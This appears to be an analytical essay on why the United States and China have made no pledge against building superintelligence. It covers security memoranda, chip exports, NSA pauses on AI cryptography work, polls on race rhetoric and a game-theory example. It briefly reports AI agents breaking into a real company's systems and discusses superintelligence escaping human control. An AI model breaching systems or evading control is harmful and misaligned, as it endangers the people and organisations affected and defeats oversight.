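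The armed forces and intelligence agencies are buying more AI. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, replacing Biden's 2024 memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees "a more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and the executive order Trump had signed three days earlier.

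Each reading fits part of the memorandum. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must adopt the best commercial and open-source systems faster, but must make sure those they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. This supports the strategic calculation reading only in that Trump wants a military advantage from the AI that companies sell. Agencies are told to use AI safely and keep it from enemies, not to build superintelligence.

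### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" was by then the official term for AI, so the name does not by itself indicate a crash programme.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World". The task force will also consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The group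 reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

Trump did not announce a laboratory, a research budget or a technical goal. A committee that consults religious organisations looks more like an answer to public worry a month before the congressional elections than a project to build superintelligence. The committee would fit well with officials not believing in superintelligence if Trump had chosen someone other than Clayton, an intelligence chief, to lead it. Clayton is an odd choice to talk to consumers, but a natural one if officials are worried about what foreign powers could do with American models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thinks the choice almost certainly reflected the AI safety work that the National Security Agency (NSA), which Clayton oversees, was doing in secret.

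### Selling chips to a rival

Chip exports are the hardest part of American policy to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it allowed sales to resume in July. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the far more powerful H200, which can train advanced models. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 export applications case by case.

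Nvidia sent H200 chips bound for China through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The arrangement angered those in Washington who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, but some officials were keen to sell. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

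Commercial pressure explains much of this. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the January decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. It also says the licences came from an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so Trump may have used chips as a concession in trade talks.

Officials confident of their lead could have made the same decision for strategic reasons. Nvidia had already replaced the H200's generation, Hopper, with a faster one, and Trump was not offering China the newest chips. Officials might also have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Huang made a version of this argument in April 2026, when he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

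However, both strategic arguments assume a long contest for markets. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, keeping a customer in 2030 would matter much less than denying a rival the means to train a better model in 2026. The sales therefore suggest that the officials who approved them did not believe superintelligence would bring such dominance, or did not expect any country to achieve it soon. The sales are not evidence that officials feared looking weak, since critics could easily call them a gift to China.

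On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang after his resignation the week before, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a small amount for a company whose total revenue was $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

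Kress did not explain the decision. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, and Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day she spoke. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, says that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The halt may mean that Washington had become stricter, or that Nvidia no longer thought the Chinese business was worth the political trouble. The halt came soon after Huang left, so the policy may have depended heavily on his lobbying, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

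### How China spends money and limits chips

Beijing did not rush to buy the chips either. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but that deliveries were still negligible, with both governments scrutinising them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

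Beijing seems to have cared more about its own chipmakers, which lose customers whenever a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, than about getting all of those chips working as soon as possible. A government that expected a short race to superintelligence would have wanted the chips quickly, so this is evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence, though it is not conclusive. Chinese companies can still train models on chips in foreign data centres, and a government that expected a long race might accept slower progress for a few years in return for a supply that Washington could not cut off. That caution looked sensible when Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

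In May 2024 China set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In January 2025 it created an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Two months later it announced a venture fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other fields, such as quantum technology and hydrogen. The largest of these funds for a single industry went to chips, which support self-reliance whatever kind of AI China builds with them.

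Companies pay for much of the frontier work in China too. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. The four American companies planned to invest more than ten times as much in 2026 alone.

Beijing does not publish separate totals for spending on AI adoption and on training frontier models. Cities also give businesses vouchers for computing time, which a factory can spend on inspecting parts and a start-up on training a model. The official adoption targets therefore don't show that most of the money goes to adoption. But no known Chinese fund has superintelligence as its stated purpose. Unless Beijing is hiding its aims, this fits disbelief in superintelligence, or at least indifference to it, better than strategic calculation.

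Among China's actions, its limits on researchers look the most like racing. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them and use them in negotiations. These fears show that Beijing sees AI expertise as a national asset, but a government could see expertise in batteries or rare earths the same way. The advice is evidence of strategic calculation in a broad sense, but it does not indicate that China wants to protect superintelligence in particular.

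The US government has similar worries about theft. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models by "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. According to MLex's *US government says foreign entities stealing AI, to coordinate defense with companies* (2026), the government's response is to share information with companies and work with them on defences. That is a mild response if the stolen models could decide who dominates the world. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

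### How the American government came to hold back models

In 2026 the American government began to restrict its own AI companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The government was responding to a group of models that could find security flaws in software very quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos.

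The executive order of 2 June asked only for voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Mythos and Fable 5. The Al Habtoor Research Centre explains that Anthropic could not check the citizenship of all its users overnight, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to release its newest model in stages, and the commerce secretary followed up with a warning by telephone.

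According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the White House soon lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, after the company agreed to add safeguards against the misuse of Fable 5 for cyberattacks. OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT 5.6 model to a small number of American organisations that the White House had approved.

These interventions weaken one possible excuse for the lack of a pledge, which is that the government has no power to restrain AI companies. Trump's June order disclaimed any power to license models, but ten days later his officials found that export control law could take one off the market. That law would be a poor basis for a ban on superintelligence, because it governs who may have a technology and does not stop an American company from training a model for its own use. But the episode shows that the administration can act quickly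 against a leading company when it wants to.

This speed seriously harmed the companies. Neil Chilson, a former White House AI adviser, complained that the government should not "hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". The Center for American Progress wants the government to disclose such restrictions and courts to be able to review them.

Strategic calculation best explains the June restrictions. Officials thought the models gave their users real power and did not want foreigners to have it. They could have imposed the restrictions without believing in superintelligence, because they were reacting to what existing models could do. They did not ask Anthropic to stop building more capable models.

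VandeHei reports that the government has also "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows down unreleased ones. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and is unsure why officials keep it secret. He does not give reasons for the individual decisions, so loss of control may have been a factor in some. The reasons known from other cases concern cyberattacks and foreign access.

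### The pause in cryptography research

A more surprising restriction concerned encryption research. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 American AI companies began to make faster progress on some of these problems than they had expected. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not broken the encryption but now thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

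The NSA asked all three companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says they complied. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google almost stopped its work in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

The companies have not publicly confirmed a pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act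 and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The companies argued that rivals would continue if America stopped. American officials usually make that argument against restraint, but this time the government was asking for the limit. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is similar in cryptography, the NSA was willing to give up more than half of the American lead in that field, without any known promise from China to stop as well.

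This restraint also serves competitive aims. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work. Such rules would let the government keep the capability while denying it to others. Some foreign cryptographers fear losing access to their own results. Intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work. That makes a pause attractive even to someone who thinks only about winning, because research that a rival can steal may help the rival more than its owner.

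Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually gave up. A country that renounced superintelligence on its own would face the same difficulty, although training a frontier model needs large data centres, which are easier to detect than mathematical research.

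### When a government that wants to win asks for limits

In the cryptography case, officials who talk about winning accepted a limit, but conditions were favourable. The companies had reported the danger, and the NSA had the expertise to judge it. The pause affected a small part of the companies' work and probably cost them little revenue. The government also knew how to use the extra time, because newer "post-quantum" encryption relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to it in the first half of 2027.

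A promise not to build superintelligence would meet few of these conditions. Nobody can show officials a superintelligent system that has escaped, and a halt would deprive the leading companies of much of their expected growth. Researchers have no method of control ready to install, so a pause could last for decades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, and he thought the government was right to decide how such work should proceed.

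The government's ownership of the results may matter more than any of this. The government can restrict code-breaking and still benefit from it, because a secret method works just as well for the NSA. It could not benefit from superintelligence in the same way if people could not control it. A clearance system would keep the model from foreigners without protecting Americans from it. Officials who think of AI as a weapon will therefore tend to respond to danger with more secrecy, even though the danger of losing control calls for not building the system.

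The pause supports the view that officials are calculating strategically and will accept a delay if continuing would endanger American secrets or give a rival an advantage. It is evidence against the broader view that they refuse any delay that might help China. It is also consistent with officials not believing in superintelligence, since they acted on results they could examine.

The secrecy offers some support for the third explanation. Officials who feared that open restraint would look weak would restrict models quietly while the president publicly rejected robust regulation, which is roughly what happened in 2026. But the NSA keeps most of its work secret, and announcing a weakness in encryption too early would have helped attackers. Officials may also have wanted to avoid a panic. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the NSA and American technology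 companies announced on 2 December that some important encryption was weaker than people had believed.

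## Studies of race rhetoric, officials' beliefs and public opinion

Governments' conduct can fit several motives, so researchers have also studied who promotes talk of a race, whom it helps and whether officials believe it. In an early paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned that calling AI development a race was risky even if nobody was racing, because the language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make careful discussion harder. If states then began to race, the risk of conflict would also grow. Their argument was conceptual, and they had no data on whether race language changes behaviour. Later researchers have collected much more material on who uses the language, but very little on its effects.

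### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines executive orders, congressional hearings, speeches and the proposals that AI companies sent to the White House while it was drafting the Action Plan. He finds the same argument throughout, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, a country should win first and regulate later, because gaining an extra month matters more to national security than any danger that oversight could prevent.

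OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state-level AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported American dominance and asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, but three years later he was asking for a slowdown.

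According to Abiri, the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows companies down enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers. He disputes all three. Against the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. On that site, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes the drop to cheaper training, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

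These figures are a good argument against expecting an ordinary lead to last for decades. The argument is weaker against expecting recursive self-improvement to make a small lead decisive, because someone who expects that would see a shrinking gap as a reason to hurry.

Abiri also writes that Washington rejects a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it. That would be direct evidence of strategic calculation, but the only document he cites there is a press release about chip exports. His article shows that officials and companies often use the race to argue against rules, but not that any particular rule, or a pledge about superintelligence, would have succeeded without that argument.

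Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though he concedes that the evidence is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to make all providers of generative AI obtain a licence in advance, but kept their rules on political content. Abiri says that party leaders present AI as a "zero-sum contest for national survival", but the statements he quotes are milder. Xi Jinping calls AI a strategic technology and the computer scientist Gao Wen calls it a commanding height in the competition between major powers, but neither mentions survival or superintelligence.

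### Who promoted the story of a Chinese race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh compared Western claims about a race with how Chinese officials and companies describe their own aims. He argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is almost entirely American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which he adds that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

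He also notes that some people in a government may expect superintelligence and want their country to have it first, while others may think it is a fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. The two groups will support many of the same policies, and they can agree on the word "race" without settling what they are racing towards. This complicates the three explanations for the missing pledge, because strategic calculation and disbelief can exist side by side in one government.

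Amadori and colleagues similarly distinguish a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence overpowers all the others, from a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work but leaves the balance of power roughly as it is. They sort experts' public statements but do not count how many officials hold each view. Two of the researchers work for ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence.

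In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, on the part that technology companies played in race rhetoric. One of the four retells much of it in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

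The race argument spread as the industry gained more to defend. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also gives the copyright example. Copyright has little to do with whether a country can control superintelligence, so its inclusion suggests that OpenAI was using the race argument partly for convenience.

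Companies have cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies. At an event described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, accepted some export controls but wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology. Nvidia went further and called the controls misguided. Each company's view of how to win matched its business fairly closely. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, while AMD and Nvidia sell chips.

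None of this proves that companies created government policy. The 2022 chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales, and Transformer traces them mainly to officials and researchers who worried about AGI, several of whom came from think tanks. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of those think tanks. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general concern about AI misuse in 2021 and 2022 narrowed into a concern about China, and then into a policy of pursuing AGI at home while slowing China down. The companies seem to have amplified a fear that some officials already had, and then used it to support their own requests.

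### The case that the race is real

The race narrative can serve the AI industry and still be true. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers, argued in 2020 that China was already a full peer of the United States in AI and that Americans were complacent about it. If he is right, the rivalry comes from two large powers' fear of each other and would exist regardless of what Altman told intelligence officials in 2017. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also treats the rivalry as a fact. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. He does not welcome the situation, which shows that someone can believe in the race without wanting to speed it up.

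Chinese companies have also become more explicit about their AGI ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's main objective in February 2025 and that September described a path beyond it to superintelligence. NBC News reported the following month that people in Washington had noticed. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. The essay in the party journal *Qiushi* shows that official publications now discuss the subject too, though as a danger rather than a goal.

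People who doubt that China is in an AI race rely heavily on what its government does not say, but a government that was racing would have good reasons to keep quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Policy papers from 2017 are also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think now, because AI has since improved far faster than most people expected.

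The most important argument against an American pledge is that it would give up the country's lead and gain nothing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

However, Beijing's failure to mention superintelligence is weak evidence either way about whether it is racing to build it. Analysts therefore have to look at what the government does, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Wu's ambitions are also those of a company that sells cloud computing, and are about as good a guide to Beijing's intentions as Altman's are to Washington's.

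Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute the claim that China would race regardless of what the United States does. They argue that American acceleration speeds China up, because the leader's discoveries leak and its successes show others what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar one. Arbel and Tokson also fear that race talk can create a security dilemma. They concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but they oppose racing to build it because nobody knows how to control it, an objection that would hold even if China were racing.

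One anecdote suggests that race rhetoric has effects abroad. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a second-hand report of one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

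### What officials believe

The Trump administration contains both of the groups that Ó hÉigeartaigh described. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, while he was the president's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Superintelligence has little role in either position.

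Vice President Vance reasoned differently when he considered a pause. Arbel and Tokson quote his concern that Americans might then "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which is almost exactly what one would expect from strategic calculation. They also quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was discussing military systems, not superintelligence, but he acknowledged that AI might not do what people intend and chose speed anyway, so disbelief in the danger cannot explain his decision.

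Joe Biden's officials may have been closer to this view than their public documents suggest. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation with Biden's senior staff had come back to China, and that the staff aimed to keep China from getting ahead in AI. If that is accurate, the milder language of Biden's orders hid a motive much like Trump's, and a change of tone in Washington would not necessarily make a pledge more likely. But the reporters were summarising unattributed conversations. Amadori and colleagues credit the passage to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, but the reporters wrote it.

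Evidence about Chinese leaders is even more indirect. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did not give one country permanent control of it. But Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, and the latest Five-Year Plan mentions AGI. Specialists cannot question the decision-makers themselves, and those who read the same texts disagree about how seriously the leadership takes AGI.

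Most American local policymakers polled in 2022 and 2023 supported government oversight of AI, but mayors and county officials will not decide whether the country renounces superintelligence. No comparable survey appears to have covered the national officials who would make that decision. The evidence of their beliefs is limited to a handful of speeches, posts and interviews, in which they had reasons to choose their words carefully. Several of these remarks also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and Krishnan may have changed his mind since then.

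### Polls on pace, leadership and superintelligence

In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% said "too slowly" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Most of the rest were unsure.

Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, the think tank RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more. The researchers took this as agreement with the White House that winning should be a top national priority. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because the question did not ask people to give anything up for the lead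 or to compare it with other priorities.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a later survey that found less enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults interviewed in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. This survey offered verbal answers and the earlier one used a different scale, so the lower figure does not prove that support has fallen.

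In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might cede the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The article gives neither the percentages nor the exact question, so it is unclear how large the majority was or how vividly the firm described losing the lead. A year earlier, a majority of voters had told the same firm that they supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Voters seem to want both AI safety and a lead over China, but to put safety first when they have to choose.

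Another poll had a similar result. TIME reported in 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, the organisation behind the poll, favours caution.

The poll question closest to a restraint pledge comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, describes online interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for proof of safety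 and control as a condition of development, and few people will object to waiting until something is proven safe. Responses might change if the question added that proof could take 30 years, or that China would not wait.

### Experiments with race messages

Polls alone cannot show whether hearing about an AI race changes people's opinions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in 2018 by randomly dividing 2,000 American adults into groups, giving them different messages and comparing their answers. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short article with one of three messages: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that an arms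 race could lead to such a war and people should use AI for the good of all humanity.

All the participants then rated how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

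The nationalist article had little effect on agreement with either statement. The article about the danger of war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The appeal to common humanity, which quoted Stephen Hawking on the same danger, had no clear effect. None of the articles raised support for cooperation much. Overall, people weakly agreed with both statements, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (correlation of −0.05).

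The experiment does not show that race rhetoric has no effect on the public. Every participant had already read that a race was starting, so it compared different comments on a race, with no control group that read nothing about one. It also measured support for military spending and for cooperation, not for regulation or a pause, and it took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

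No published experiment seems to have told some people that China is ahead in AI and then measured their support for regulation or a pause, so there is no effect size to report for the most important claim here. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey provides some indirect evidence. It found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% against 30%), and women more likely than men (41% against 31%). Yet Democrats and women were also less likely to call American leadership very important. If believing that China is ahead made people want to race, one would expect the opposite. The groups also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot settle the question.

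### To whom a leader would look weak

If leaders refuse a pledge for fear of looking weak, polls suggest that American voters are not the main reason for that fear. Most want AI to slow down, and a majority would accept stricter rules even if they reduced the country's lead somewhat. A president who proposed a conditional pledge would start with a good deal of public sympathy. Voters might still turn against a specific pledge if opponents called it a surrender to China, and nobody has polled voters on a pledge described that way.

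Bernie Sanders drew criticism in spring 2026 when he appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel in Washington and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded lobby group, said politicians like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

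Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority". Most voters who want stricter rules probably do not choose a candidate on that basis, but the fund exists to reward and punish politicians over AI. A member of Congress could therefore know that the public favours restraint and still expect to be attacked for proposing it.

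This version of the fear is narrower than a worry about national humiliation, and it ties the third explanation to the industry's lobbying. It applies better to members of Congress than to Trump, who cannot run for president again and has himself dismissed the danger. All of these polls and experiments took place in the United States, so they provide little evidence about other countries. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and a British prime minister has less reason to fear an American political fund. Governments in Beijing and London may care more about the reactions of foreign rivals or investors, which opinion polls do not measure.

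## What the formal models of an AI race show

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study whether a government that understood its own interests would join a race to superintelligence. They put a value on each outcome, assume that each state wants the best result for itself, and look for stable outcomes, in which neither state could do better by changing its choice alone. The models can show which beliefs would make it reasonable to refuse a pledge, but they cannot predict what the United States or China will do, because the values are guesses.

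### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two states each decide whether to race or refrain. A state gets 10 if it wins and −10 if it loses, and both get −100 if there is a catastrophe. If both refrain, each gets 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state, losing it −10, a catastrophe −100, and no race 0. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 12% if both do, because they hurry each other. If only one races, it can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the other can expect 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each can expect −0.12 × 100 = −12. A state therefore does better by racing whether its rival refrains (4.5 against 0) or races (−12 against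 −14.5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −12 although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither raced.

If the risk is 12% whether one state races or both do, the lone racer gets 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2, and the state that refrains gets 0.88 × (−10) − 0.12 × 100 = −20.8. If both race, each still gets −12. Each state now prefers to refrain if the other refrains (0 against −3.2) and to race if the other races (−12 against −20.8).

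Finally, suppose the risk is 12% if one side races but 30% if both do. A lone racer still gets −3.2 and its rival −20.8, but if both race, each gets −0.30 × 100 = −30. Each side now does better by refraining, whatever its rival does.

| Perceived risk | One state races: racer | One state races: other state | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with one racer, 12% with two | 4.5 | −14.5 | −12 | Race, whatever the rival does |
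| 12% with one racer, 12% with two | −3.2 | −20.8 | −12 | Do what the rival does |
| 12% with one racer, 30% with two | −3.2 | −20.8 | −30 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

With these values, racing alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9%. Once a rival is racing, a state's choice depends on how much danger a second racer would add. If joining adds little, the state has reason to join, because it faces about the same risk of catastrophe either way and gains a chance of winning.

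### What a pledge would change

When a lone racer runs only a 5% risk, the rival would race even if the other state made a unilateral pledge not to. The pledge would reduce the risk from 12% to 5%, but the state that kept it would get −14.5 instead of −12. Officials who doubt that anyone could lose control of AI would put the risk of racing alone at 5% or lower, so this case represents their view. Officials who think superintelligence is impossible would see no prize to race for.

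A pledge helps most when the risk is 12% regardless of whether one state races or both do, provided the rival believes the pledge. The rival then does better by refraining too, and each state's payoff rises from −12 to 0. If the rival does not believe the pledge and races, the state that kept its word gets −20.8. The obstacle here is mistrust, but some uncertainty is tolerable, since refraining is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to refrain. A reciprocal halt would avoid most of the danger of being left behind.

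If a second racer would raise the risk to 30%, a pledge costs nothing, because the state would refrain even if its rival raced.

Race framing can move a government from one of these situations to another by changing what it thinks is at stake. Suppose the risk is 12% either way, but officials come to value winning at 14 instead of 10. Racing alone is then worth 0.88 × 14 − 12 = 0.32, slightly better than mutual restraint, so the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the risk is 12% with one racer and 30% with two, but officials come to value losing at −30. Against a racer, refraining is then worth −38.4 and racing −37, so a state that would have refrained whatever its rival did will now refrain only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

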